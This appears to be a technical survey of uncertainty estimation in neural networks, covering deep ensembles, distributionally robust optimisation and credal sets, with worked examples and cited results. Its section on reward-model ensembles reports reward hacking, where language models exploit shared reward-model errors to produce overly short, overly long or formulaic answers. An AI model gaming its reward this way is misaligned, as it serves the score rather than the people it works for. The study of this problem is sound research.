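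This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that disagreement merely reflects chance in the optimisation. Disagreement does come from that chance, but on familiar data the chance seems to account for most of the uncertainty that retraining can reveal.

The theory behind the reply is weaker than the measurements. Jain and Bates prove that reweighting gives the correct mutual information for large datasets, provided that the model can represent the true relation and the data determine its parameters. Under those conditions, each dataset has essentially one best fit, and training runs that find it give the same answer whatever the seed. In the experiments, a large part of the disagreement comes from the seed, which suggests that real networks don't meet the conditions. Jain and Bates also call the assumptions tenuous for deep networks.

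Their theorem also shows why the result cannot settle the case of distribution shift. It gives an approximate formula for the epistemic uncertainty at a test input when there are n training examples:

epistemic uncertainty ≈ (1/2n) × sum over classes of (σₖ² / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k, and σₖ²/n is approximately the variance of the model's estimate of pₖ. Doubling the dataset therefore halves the uncertainty at every input. But in Young's two-region problem, examples from X = 0 never reduce the uncertainty at X = 1. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it applies only when the data determine all the parameters.

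Reweighting doesn't help either, because it cannot add pictures of a disease that the training set lacks. Any disagreement about that disease has to come from the random seeds, and adding more networks cannot make up for the missing pictures. Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data, which may be good advice when the inputs are familiar.

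The skin-lesion experiment is also limited because all the ensemble members share the same features. Jain and Bates had only 900 training images, benign and malignant, so they took a network that others had trained on a different image task, kept its 2,048 output features fixed, and trained only a small network on top of them. If those features don't distinguish two kinds of lesion, no member can tell them apart, and neither part of the split reflects this failure.

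### Graph networks that converge to the same function

In some networks, changing the random seed makes very little difference, even when the data would allow the ensemble's members to disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks that make predictions about graphs, such as road maps or molecules. In these networks, each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing.

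The first example was a road network with traffic speeds measured at some locations. Each method was scored by its negative log-likelihood, the cross-entropy loss extended to numerical predictions, for which lower is better. A trivial baseline that predicted the same bell curve for every location scored 1.37. A single graph network predicted the speeds more accurately but was so overconfident that it scored 2.51. A five-member ensemble scored 2.39, so disagreement among its members did little to correct the overconfidence. A Gaussian process on the graph scored 0.98, and its uncertainty increased away from the measured locations. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the training locations.

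This was the worst of the eight datasets. On most of the others, ensembles improved only slightly on a single network. The likelihood gain measures this improvement as how much more probability, on a geometric average, the ensemble gives to the correct answers. In older work on images, the gain was around 20%. For graph networks, it was below 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, with a maximum of roughly 14%.

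For the regression tasks, Vieira and colleagues could check where the gain came from by keeping the ensemble's average prediction but replacing its uncertainty estimate with that of one randomly chosen member. The gain was almost unchanged on two of the three datasets they examined, so the ensembles had improved mainly because averaging made the predictions slightly more accurate.

Vieira and colleagues then tested two datasets under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label is supposed to stay the same. They ranked the nodes by how densely their neighbours connect to one another, trained on the sparsest neighbourhoods and tested on the densest. Errors increased considerably. On the regression dataset, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Yet the ensemble's likelihood gain over a single network was below 3% on this dataset,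 less than on familiar data, and below 1% on the classification dataset.

For classification, such a small gain is fairly direct evidence that the members agree, since averaging lowers the loss whenever they assign different probabilities to the correct class. For regression it is less direct evidence, because the gain combines better predictions with better uncertainty estimates.

A network made by averaging the members' weights generally performed worse than a single member, which suggests that the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. In Rügamer's analysis, such agreement is justified because the data determine the function, but here the members still agreed even though their errors had grown.

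Message passing offers a partial explanation, since it tends to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions. Vieira and colleagues measure the roughness of a set of predictions by summing the squared differences between the predictions of connected nodes. Suppose every member fits the training nodes exactly, so the members agree there. Let R be the average roughness of the members' predictions, and R₀ the lowest roughness an exact fit can have. Then R − R₀ limits how much the members can disagree on the other nodes.

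For a node k connections away from a training node, this puts a limit on the variance of the predictions:

variance ≤ k × (R − R₀)

This is because a deviation d must build up over k steps. If it is spread evenly, each squared difference is (d/k)² and the total is d²/k. Any other way of reaching d is rougher. If R − R₀ is 0.01, the variance is at most 0.01 one step from a training node and at most 0.25 at 25 steps. The limit rises with distance, as one would want, but it is only an upper limit, so the members' disagreement need not rise with it.

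The graph networks all tend towards smooth predictions, whatever their seed, because the tendency comes from the architecture. This doesn't show that image classifiers behave the same way. Even for graph networks, other methods can do better. On the road network, a Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32, slightly better than the trivial baseline.

### Cars with an unfamiliar rear end

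*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, by Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), gives a more favourable example. It tests networks that replace slow simulations in computer-aided engineering (CAE). Five networks learned from 3,252 fastbacks (cars with a sloping rear) to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface. The test set had 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (whose rear is fairly similar) and 100 estate cars (whose rear is much blunter). The simulations contain no random noise, so every error reflects something the networks failed to learn.

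| Body style | Pressure error relative to fastbacks | Disagreement on pressure relative to fastbacks | AUROC against fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 1.04 | 1.01 | 56% |
| Estate | 1.35 | 1.11 | 88% |

Ensemble disagreement separated estate cars from fastbacks well, and better than dropout or a Gaussian process attached to the same kind of network. For notchbacks it was close to chance, with a 95% interval from 48% to 64%. This is a minor failure, because the pressure error was only about 4% higher on notchbacks.

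A more serious problem appears with estate cars, where the pressure error was 35% higher than for fastbacks but disagreement was only 11% higher. Despite the good AUROC, an engineer who relied on the amount of disagreement would underestimate how much worse the predictions had become.

Disagreement was also too small on familiar cars. For new fastbacks, the 95% intervals contained the correct value 68% of the time. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the uncertainty for each predicted quantity by a constant between 2.6 and 3.4, fitted on separate fastbacks. Coverage was then about 95% for all three body styles. This resembles Young's linear ensemble, whose disagreement has the right pattern but an arbitrary scale. The result is good evidence that a rescaled ensemble can remain useful under a moderate shift, though it comes from one ensemble and one family of shapes.

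### Reward models that share their mistakes

When developers align a language model, the training itself creates the distribution shift. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers by how much human raters would probably like them. It learns from pairs of answers for which a person has chosen the better one. If it scores two answers 1 point apart, the usual formula gives a 73% probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

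This training can lead to reward hacking, where the language model obtains high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. As training continues, the language model's answers differ more and more from those that the raters compared, and training favours answers that the reward model overrates. An ensemble of reward models could help if its members make different errors. Suppose four members score a bad answer 2 and a fifth scores it −3. The average is 1, and subtracting the standard deviation of 2 gives −1, so the answer is no longer attractive. If all five score it 2, the standard deviation is 0 and the combined score stays at 2 with either calculation.

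In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much diversity different seeds provide. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models at each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing summaries that are faithful to a news article.

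On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when used to select answers. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of several answers, models built on a different pre-trained copy rated its choices clearly lower than it did. Models built on the same copy also overrated those choices. In both the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, two models from different copies chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

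Disagreement also increased when a reward model guided the training of a language model on the Reddit task, as the favourable view of ensembles predicts for shifted data. The reward models' rankings of the new answers became less similar as training went on, particularly if the language model was free to move far from its starting point.

Ensembles whose members differed in their pre-training seed protected against reward hacking better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and both did better than a single reward model. The pre-training seed controlled the sample of pre-training text as well as the initial weights, so different data may account for some of this advantage. Either way, five fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained model leave out much of the uncertainty that comes from pre-training. The members of Jain and Bates's skin-lesion ensembles similarly share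 their features.

Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Language models trained for faithful summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The ensembles failed to prevent this because all their members made similar errors. The members probably did so because they had all learned from the same human judgements, in which features such as length correlate with approval.

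These models are small by present standards, although the difference between shared and separate pre-training did not disappear as size increased within the range tested. Later work has concentrated on reducing the compute that ensembles need, and *Helping or Herding?* notes that some of these ensembles vary only the fine-tuning. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a different reward-model design, describes two kinds of ensemble. One has several small output layers on a shared network, and the other has members that differ in a small set of added weights (LoRA). The LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than those with only separate output layers. This fits the earlier finding that members need to differ in more than their last step, but members built on one pre-trained network can still share its errors.

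Disagreement often rises on unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Each network minimises its own loss on the training data, regardless of whether the networks disagree on other inputs. Tangsali and colleagues point out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Using it to warn of a particular shift therefore requires testing it on examples of that shift.

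## What does distributionally robust optimisation prepare a network for?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares a network for data that may differ from the training data, provided they follow some distribution in a set that the developer chooses before training. Its guarantee covers only the distributions in that set, so the first thing to find out about a DRO method is which distributions the set contains.

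### The worst-case objective

Let U be the chosen set and Q any distribution in it. DRO solves

minimise over networks: the largest average loss under any Q in U

Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.2 on the training hospital's patients and 1.0 on a clinic's patients, while network B has 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary training (ERM) minimises the loss on the hospital's patients alone, so it selects A. DRO minimises the worst average loss over the distributions in U. If U contains both populations, the worst loss is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, so DRO selects B. If U contains only the training distribution, DRO and ERM are the same.

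Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), credits Herbert Scarf with the first example, from 1958, in which a newsvendor must decide how many papers to stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Planning methods at the time assumed a known probability distribution, which was often unrealistic. Later methods guarded against the worst single outcome and ignored probabilities, which could make them far too cautious. DRO lies between the two, because it uses average losses without assuming that the distribution behind them is known.

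### Choosing the set

Scarf's set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so the set includes some that a large dataset would rule out. Machine learning mostly uses sets that can be adjusted to stay closer to the training data.

One option is to divide the training data into known groups and let their proportions vary freely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. Most waterbirds in it appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. They made four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The average loss on a mixture of groups can't exceed the loss on the worst group, so the worst mixture consists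 of that group alone. If the groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the DRO objective is 0.9.

The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. Group DRO prepares the network for a test set made up entirely of such images, 86 times their share of the training set. This holds only if the network doesn't already fit every training image. Someone also has to know in advance which groups matter and label every training example by group.

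Another option, which needs no groups, lets the weight of each training example vary within a limit. The limit can apply to each weight separately, which gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), or to the total deviation of the weights from 1. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such general sets of distributions can make a network too pessimistic, because training prepares it for implausible ones.

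Wasserstein sets allow the inputs themselves to change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein set, or ball, contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data.

| Set | What may change | What the developer must supply | New inputs possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups | The proportions of the groups | A group label for every training example | No |
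| CVaR | The weight of each example, up to a cap | The cap | No |
| Total deviation | All weights, within a shared budget | The budget | No |
| Wasserstein | The examples themselves | A distance between examples and a radius | Yes |

### Training on the worst fraction

CreDRO uses the CVaR set. Each of the N training examples gets a weight between 0 and 1/δ, and the weights must average 1. The worst case is the choice of weights that makes the weighted average loss as large as possible:

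CVaR at level δ = the largest possible value of (1/N) × (w₁ × loss 1 + … + w_N × loss N)

Moving weight from a lower-loss example to a higher-loss one increases this sum. The worst case therefore gives the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then the second-highest, and so on. With a cap of 1/δ, the total weight N is used up after δN examples. Each of these has weight 1/δ and the rest have weight 0, so CVaR is the average loss over the δN examples with the highest losses.

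A batch of eight photographs might have losses of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. The network would have given the correct class a probability of 95% for the first photograph and 9% for the last.

| δ | Photographs that count | Weight of each | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.125 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |

At δ = 1 this is ordinary training. At δ = 0.5, the four easiest photographs do not affect the next weight update. If the network gets worse on them, their losses rise and they may return to the worst half.

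Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also give an equivalent formula that avoids sorting:

CVaR at level δ = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + (1/δ) × (average amount by which losses exceed t)

For the batch above with δ = 0.5, the best threshold is 0.3. The last three losses exceed it by 0.3, 0.9 and 2.1, which averages to 0.4125 over all eight photographs. Doubling this and adding 0.3 gives 1.125 again. Only losses above the threshold matter, and training can adjust the threshold together with the network's weights.

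Lowering δ makes the solution depend less on how many examples each population has. In an example from Duchi and Namkoong (2018), *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, several populations have different means, and the task is to choose one value with a small squared distance from all of them. If 90% of the data are centred on 0 and 10% on 10, ordinary training gives 1. As δ approaches 0, the CVaR solution approaches 5, the midpoint, which minimises the larger of the two populations' losses. The method doesn't need labels showing which population each example belongs to.

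### The shortcut within each batch

Networks learn from small batches, so finding the worst half of a whole training set before every update would be slow. The usual shortcut is to compute the losses of one batch and use only the highest ones. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a heuristic used by several earlier methods. One of these, by Kawaguchi and Lu, keeps the k highest losses in each batch. Levy and colleagues note that this is essentially their own CVaR estimate.

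The shortcut underestimates the true objective whenever the hard examples are unevenly distributed between batches. Suppose the eight photographs above arrive in two batches of four. If the four easiest are in one batch and the four hardest in the other, the worst halves have average losses of 0.15 and 1.8. Their mean is 0.975, below the correct 1.125, because the first batch contains only easy photographs and two of them are counted. If each batch contains two of the four hardest, the mean is exactly 1.125. The shortcut's estimate averages 1.10 over all ways of drawing four of the eight photographs.

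Levy and colleagues proved that the batch objective never exceeds the full one on average, and that the gap is at most of order B/√(δn), where B is the largest possible loss and n is the batch size. The bound is looser for small δ, where only a few examples in each batch count. In their experiments with digits and ImageNet photographs, the resulting error was small for most batches of more than about ten examples. Processing the whole dataset for every update took between 9 and 36 times as much work as using medium-sized batches. The proof also covers deep networks, but the experiments trained only linear classifiers on the fixed features of an existing network.

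Huang and colleagues also noticed that some examples may never be among the hardest in their batch, so the network would never learn from them. They therefore used whole batches for the last part of training. When they increased this part from none to 20% of training on PACS, a benchmark whose test images differ in style from the training images, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.0%. However, it fell from 83.7% to 83.3% when they selected the final model using labelled data from the test distribution, which a developer would normally lack.

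### Which shifts the CVaR set contains

The shifts CVaR covers follow from its definition. No example can have a weight above 1/δ, so a group with a share s of the training data can make up at most s/δ of any distribution in the set. At δ = 0.5, a group can at most double its share, so if elderly patients are 5% of the training data, the set includes populations in which they are up to 10%. Covering a clinic that treats only elderly patients would require a δ of 0.05 or less.

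Duchi and Namkoong's description of the set leads to the same limit. A distribution belongs to the set exactly if the training distribution is a mixture in which that distribution has a share of at least δ. CVaR at 0.5 therefore prepares the network for every subpopulation that contains at least half of the training population, including those nobody has named.

Wang and colleagues keep δ at 0.5 or above in CreDRO, because training on very few examples per batch can make the updates large and unstable. With a batch of 128 photographs, δ = 0.5 leaves 64, but δ = 0.05 would leave only six. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the hard examples may come from minority groups and so imitate a later shift. This is possible, but the cap limits a minority of 5% to 10% of the weight in the full objective, even if the network gets all of the minority's photographs wrong.

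A limit on the total deviation of the weights can let a small group grow much more than CVaR's cap on each weight does. Levy and colleagues measure this deviation as half the average of (weight − 1)². CVaR at δ = 0.5 doubles half of the weights and sets the others to zero, which gives a deviation of 0.5 and lets a 5% group reach a share of at most 10%. If the same deviation may be distributed in any way, that group can reach about 27%. A phrase such as "moderate shift" can therefore mean very different things for a rare disease, depending on how the shift is limited.

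The limits are also asymmetric. In the first section's example, half of the training moles were malignant, but only 1% of the moles at the clinic were. The share of harmless moles rises from 50% to 99%, which gives them a weight of 1.98. This is just within the cap of 2, so the set at δ = 0.5 includes the clinic. For the opposite shift, from 1% malignant to 50%, malignant moles would need a weight of 50, which requires δ = 0.02.

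### A covered shift is not always one where DRO helps

Suppose half of the training moles are irregular and half are regular, and that 90% of the irregular moles and 10% of the regular ones are malignant. ERM learns to output 0.9 as the probability of malignancy for an irregular mole and 0.1 for a regular one. The 10% of moles whose diagnosis doesn't match their appearance have high losses. CVaR at δ = 0.5 doubles their share to 20%, so the outputs with the lowest worst-case loss are 0.8 for irregular moles and 0.2 for regular ones.

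| Training | Loss on the worst half | Loss on the training population | Loss at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.545 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.362 |

DRO has the lower loss in the worst case, as intended, but the higher loss at the clinic, even though the clinic's distribution belongs to the set. Someone who knew the clinic's proportions and corrected for them could reach a loss of about 0.04 there. DRO hedges against a different shift, in which more moles have a misleading appearance, and doesn't estimate the clinic's proportions. Duchi and Namkoong caution that the worst-case objective doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement on ERM for other shifts.

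One of their simulations shows when hedging can help. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with 10% of the labels flipped, then gradually rotated the rule that generated the test labels. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust classifier had the lowest after a large rotation. By the end, the rotation had reversed every label. No classifier could have learned this reversal from the training data, so the robust one probably did better mainly by being less confident in its wrong answers.

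The simulation and the mole example also show that reweighting can represent some changes in the relation between input and label. Each weight applies to an input together with its label, so the share of irregular moles that are malignant can be 80% in one distribution and 90% in another. But reweighting can make such a change only if both labels already occur with similar inputs in the training data. If every training example of a type of mole is labelled "harmless" and pathologists later decide that the type is malignant, no set of weights can produce the new label.

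### Changed probabilities, unchanged decisions

The ERM and CVaR networks in the table would make the same diagnoses, calling irregular moles malignant and regular ones harmless, because 0.9 and 0.8 are both above one half. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that this is a general problem for reweighting methods.

The simplest version of their argument counts errors instead of averaging cross-entropy losses. If a classifier makes errors on 10% of the training population, the worst half contains all of them, for an error rate of 20%. A classifier with 12% errors has 24% in its worst half. Dividing by δ doesn't change which classifier is better, so the search for the lowest worst-case error rate leads back to the classifier with the lowest ordinary one. (The order disappears only when the worst fraction consists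 entirely of errors.)

Real training uses losses such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for these losses and a broad class of reweighting sets, assuming that the network can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly. The worst-case solution then makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution, wherever the worst-case weights are not zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that such sets are too flexible, and propose restricting them using knowledge of how the likely shift is structured.

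Experiments suggest that the theorem describes a real tendency, but that DRO can still improve somewhat on ERM when the network is limited. Levy and colleagues added 600 images of typed digits to 60,000 images of handwritten ones. Compared with ERM, DRO lowered the cross-entropy loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5 to 27%, but raised accuracy on it only slightly. On ImageNet, DRO lowered the loss on the ten worst classes by 5 to 10% and raised accuracy on them by about 4 percentage points. However, average accuracy fell by roughly one point, and average loss rose by up to 10%.

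The theorem is less damaging for an ensemble that estimates uncertainty than for a classifier that only has to choose a class, because members trained with different values of δ can make the same decisions and still output different probabilities. In the mole example, ERM outputs 0.9 for an irregular mole and CVaR at 0.5 outputs 0.8. The outputs differ because one irregular mole in ten is harmless. If all irregular moles were malignant and all regular ones harmless, both methods would push the output for an irregular mole towards 1, and the difference would disappear. The spread in this example therefore depends on noise in the outcome as well as on the assumed shift.

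### When a high loss means a wrong label

A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose the irregular moles recorded as harmless were actually malignant. The losses would be the same as before, so CVaR would again double the weight of these records and lower the output from 0.9 to 0.8, although the correct output would now be 1. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong and the network has learned the rest, the wrong labels have the highest losses, and δ = 0.5 raises their share of the total weight to 10%.

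Hu and colleagues explain this sensitivity by relating DRO to ordinary training. For a network with a single output, any solution that DRO training can converge to is also a solution that ordinary training can converge to with a steeper loss function. The steeper loss gives more weight to examples that already have high losses. Hu and colleagues warn that this makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers without necessarily making it more robust to shift.

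Robust statistics, an older field, is designed to protect estimates from a few corrupted data points. DRO assumes that the data are correct but that future conditions may be worse. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many estimators from robust statistics do the opposite of DRO, because they minimise the loss under the *best* distribution in a set. This reduces the influence of extreme examples, whereas DRO increases it.

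DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), a 2021 method, combines the two by discarding the highest losses and then averaging the worst of the rest. In the batch of eight photographs, it would drop the loss of 2.4 and average the next four, which lowers the objective from 1.125 to 0.575. This helps if the dropped photograph had a wrong label, but if it showed a rare melanoma that the network had failed to recognise, DORO has removed an example that DRO is meant to emphasise. In the Waterbirds data, waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the images, so discarding the highest 2% of losses could remove the whole group. The losses alone do not distinguish wrong labels from rare cases, so someone has to check labels or estimate how many are wrong.

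### Beyond the training data

CVaR only reweights existing training examples, so an input with zero probability under the training distribution still has zero probability after any reweighting. In Young's two-region problem, where all training examples have X = 0, the CVaR objective has no term for X = 1 at any value of δ. Training with it therefore provides no information about the label at X = 1, and any change in the network's output there is a side effect of what it learned at X = 0. This follows from the definition, and it is equally true for known groups and for limits on total deviation.

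Results on benchmarks of real photographs are less clear-cut. Huang and colleagues compared methods on four datasets whose test images differ from the training images mainly in style or setting, and on three where a misleading feature stops predicting the label. Group DRO averaged 68.9% accuracy on the first kind, against 70.5% for ERM, and 63.7% on the second, against 63.1% for ERM. One would expect this pattern if reweighting can change the proportions in the training data but can't add new styles. However, most of the gap on the first kind came from one dataset.

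Keeping only the hardest examples in each batch, which is closer to CreDRO's rule, didn't follow the pattern. It raised accuracy from 81.5 to 82.2% on PACS and lowered it from 86.3 to 85.8% on CelebA, a dataset of faces where gender is misleading evidence of hair colour. Both changes are small. A network may learn more general features from hard photographs, so training on them can help with new styles, which the CVaR guarantee doesn't cover.

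A Wasserstein set can include distributions with inputs that are absent from the training data. In the two-region problem, let the distance between X = 0 and X = 1 be 1, and suppose that an example keeps its label when it moves. A ball of radius 0.05 then includes distributions with up to 5% of the examples at X = 1. The worst case moves examples with whichever label the network gives the lower probability at X = 1, so the best output there is 0.5.

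This is a sensible prediction for someone who knows nothing about X = 1, and better than whatever the starting weights give. But it is the best output for every member of an ensemble, so if all members train against this set, their disagreement at X = 1 goes to zero, as in Young's collapsed ensembles.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a small distance. If the loss changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, then moving examples by an average of 0.05 can raise the average loss by at most 0.15. Training against a Wasserstein set therefore favours networks whose losses change slowly around the training examples. Hu and colleagues note that such training can protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. A slightly blurred photograph of a mole may also be close to the original in pixel terms. A photograph of a different skin disease probably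 isn't close to any training example, and a ball large enough to include it would also include many meaningless images.

The computation required is another drawback. Sorting the losses gives the exact worst case for CVaR, but a Wasserstein set requires a search for the most damaging changes to the inputs. Duchi and Namkoong wrote in 2018 that practical reformulations existed only in restricted cases, and they chose reweighting partly for this reason.

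Huang and colleagues also tried changing a network's internal features instead of its inputs. Their method temporarily removes the features that contribute most to a prediction, so the network has to use others. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water would then have to use the bird as well. This creates combinations of features that may not occur in the training data, and it needs no measure of distance between images. Combined with selecting hard examples, the method reached 83.4% on PACS, against 81.5% for ERM. On CelebA and NICO, where misleading features are the main problem, the improvement over ERM was not statistically significant.

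None of these methods uses information about the place where the network will work. Photographs from the clinic can supply some, even without labels. Two networks can be trained to fit the labelled hospital data, with a penalty for agreeing on the clinic's photographs. DivDis and D-BAT, both from 2022, are methods of this kind. A suitable penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own output. If both output 0.5, this probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.693. If one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.198.

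In the two-region problem, training on unlabelled examples at X = 1 would push one network towards label 0 and the other towards label 1. The labelled data is consistent with either label there, so the ensemble would disagree at X = 1, as it should. A single label from X = 1 would then show which network to keep.

The amount of disagreement would still be arbitrary. The penalty is lowest when the networks output exactly 0 and 1, which gives a disagreement of 0.693 nats. In Young's version with 10% noise, the correct value is 0.368 nats, but unlabelled inputs contain no information about the noise. The term also rewards disagreement about familiar moles in the clinic's photographs, where only the fit to the labelled data keeps the networks in agreement. Its strength must therefore be chosen carefully, as with repulsive ensembles. The developer also needs photographs from the clinic before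 the network is used there, so the method can't prepare an ensemble for a disease that first appears later.

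## How can a set of probabilities express ignorance?

A network's output of (0.5, 0.5) for a mole can reflect either ignorance or randomness, and any single probability has the same ambiguity. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and found it fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and someone with a bent coin that nobody has tossed would probably do the same.

The two coins differ in their lower and upper probabilities, which are the lowest and highest probabilities of an event that someone still considers possible. For the fair coin both are 0.5. For the bent coin they are 0 and 1, or perhaps 0.2 and 0.8 for someone who doubts that a coin can be more lopsided than that. All the distributions still considered possible form a credal set. This set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García,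 Chau and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi (1980) and the statistician Peter Walley (1991) for this idea. Each distribution in the set describes randomness in the outcome, and the size of the set describes ignorance.

A Bayesian can also tell the coins apart, by putting a probability distribution over the bent coin's chance of heads. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) reply that such a distribution always adds assumptions beyond which candidates are plausible. For example, two distributions that both seem to express ignorance can give different predictions. If every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally probable, the next toss lands heads with probability 1/2, but if every value of the *squared* chance is equally probable, that probability is 2/3.

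The interval from 0 to 1 avoids this choice, but anyone who uses it learns nothing from data, because ten heads in a row are still possible with a coin that lands heads once in a hundred tosses. A useful credal set needs a rule for dropping implausible candidates, which is also an assumption.

### Intervals that fit together

A probability interval gives a lower and an upper bound for one class. One interval per class defines a credal set, which contains every distribution that respects all the bounds. The set is non-empty exactly when

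sum of lower bounds ≤ 1 ≤ sum of upper bounds

Lower bounds of 0.6 for "harmless" and 0.5 for "malignant" add up to 1.1, so no distribution satisfies both.

Even when the set is not empty, some bounds may be unreachable, meaning that no distribution in the set attains them. With the intervals [0.5, 0.9], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3], the first class cannot have a probability above 0.8, because the other two must each have at least 0.1. In a non-empty set, an upper bound is reachable if it and the other classes' lower bounds add up to at most 1, and a lower bound is reachable if it and the other classes' upper bounds add up to at least 1.

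Intervals taken from an ensemble always pass these tests. If the bounds for each class are the lowest and highest probabilities any member gives it, the set contains every member's prediction, and the member that supplied a bound attains it. Networks that output intervals directly need another way to guarantee this.

### The box and the convex hull

Suppose the mole classifier has three classes and an ensemble of three members outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The lowest and highest values for each class give the intervals [0.5, 0.7], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3]. These intervals define a credal set, called the box, which contains every probability distribution over the three classes whose values lie within them.

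The convex hull is smaller and contains only the weighted averages of the three predictions. For example, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) belongs to the box but not to the hull. Only the second member gives the first class a probability as low as 0.5, so any average that includes another member gives that class more than 0.5. With two classes, the box and the hull are always the same.

We can score either set by its entropy gap, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in it minus the lowest. We find the highest entropy in the box by starting every class at its lower bound and raising the smallest probabilities together until the total is 1. Here the lower bounds are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), and sharing the missing 0.3 equally between the last two classes gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with an entropy of 1.040 nats. The lowest entropy is always at a corner of the set, here (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and equals 0.802 nats.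 The entropy gap of the box is therefore 0.238 nats.

The highest entropy in the hull is 1.030 nats, at the second member, and the gap is 0.228 nats. The disagreement formula gives only 0.040 nats for the same three predictions. Disagreement is an average over the members, while the gap is a range between extremes, so a gap nearly six times as large doesn't imply six times as much ignorance.

The difference matters most when one member's output differs from the rest. If one member gives a mole a 0.99 probability of being harmless and another gives 0.5, the disagreement is 0.193 nats and the entropy gap is 0.637 nats. Adding 18 more members that output 0.99 lowers the disagreement to 0.062 nats but leaves the gap unchanged.

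Adding members can widen the box but never shrink it. In Wang and colleagues' CreDRO experiments, the average gap on familiar CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.198 with five members to 0.327 with 20. An alarm threshold chosen for one ensemble size is therefore wrong for another.

Wang and colleagues also compared the box and the hull as OOD detectors, using the same CreDRO networks for both. With 20 members, CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the foreign one, the AUROC was 97.4% for the box and 97.2% for the hull. The box's AUROC was 0.2 to 1.0 points higher across all five foreign datasets and all four ensemble sizes. This advantage almost disappeared at a fixed threshold. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the SVHN images, the 20-member ensembles falsely flagged 9.0% of familiar images with the box and 9.4% with the hull, and the rates were equal for two of the other foreign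 datasets.

Computing time is a stronger reason to prefer the box. Wang and colleagues find the highest entropy with a general numerical solver. For the box, the solver adjusts one number per class, however many members there are. For the hull, it adjusts one weight per member and recomputes the average of all the predictions at every step. With five ordinary networks, scoring the test images took 124 seconds with the box and 308 with the hull. Finding the lowest entropy for the hull is easy, because one of the members' predictions always has it.

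### Objections to the entropy gap

González-García and colleagues accept the highest entropy as a measure of total uncertainty, although it can be slow to compute. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) likewise notes that it satisfies quite a number of axioms. But González-García and colleagues object to subtracting the lowest entropy, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty, from the total, because the resulting gap has no clear meaning of its own.

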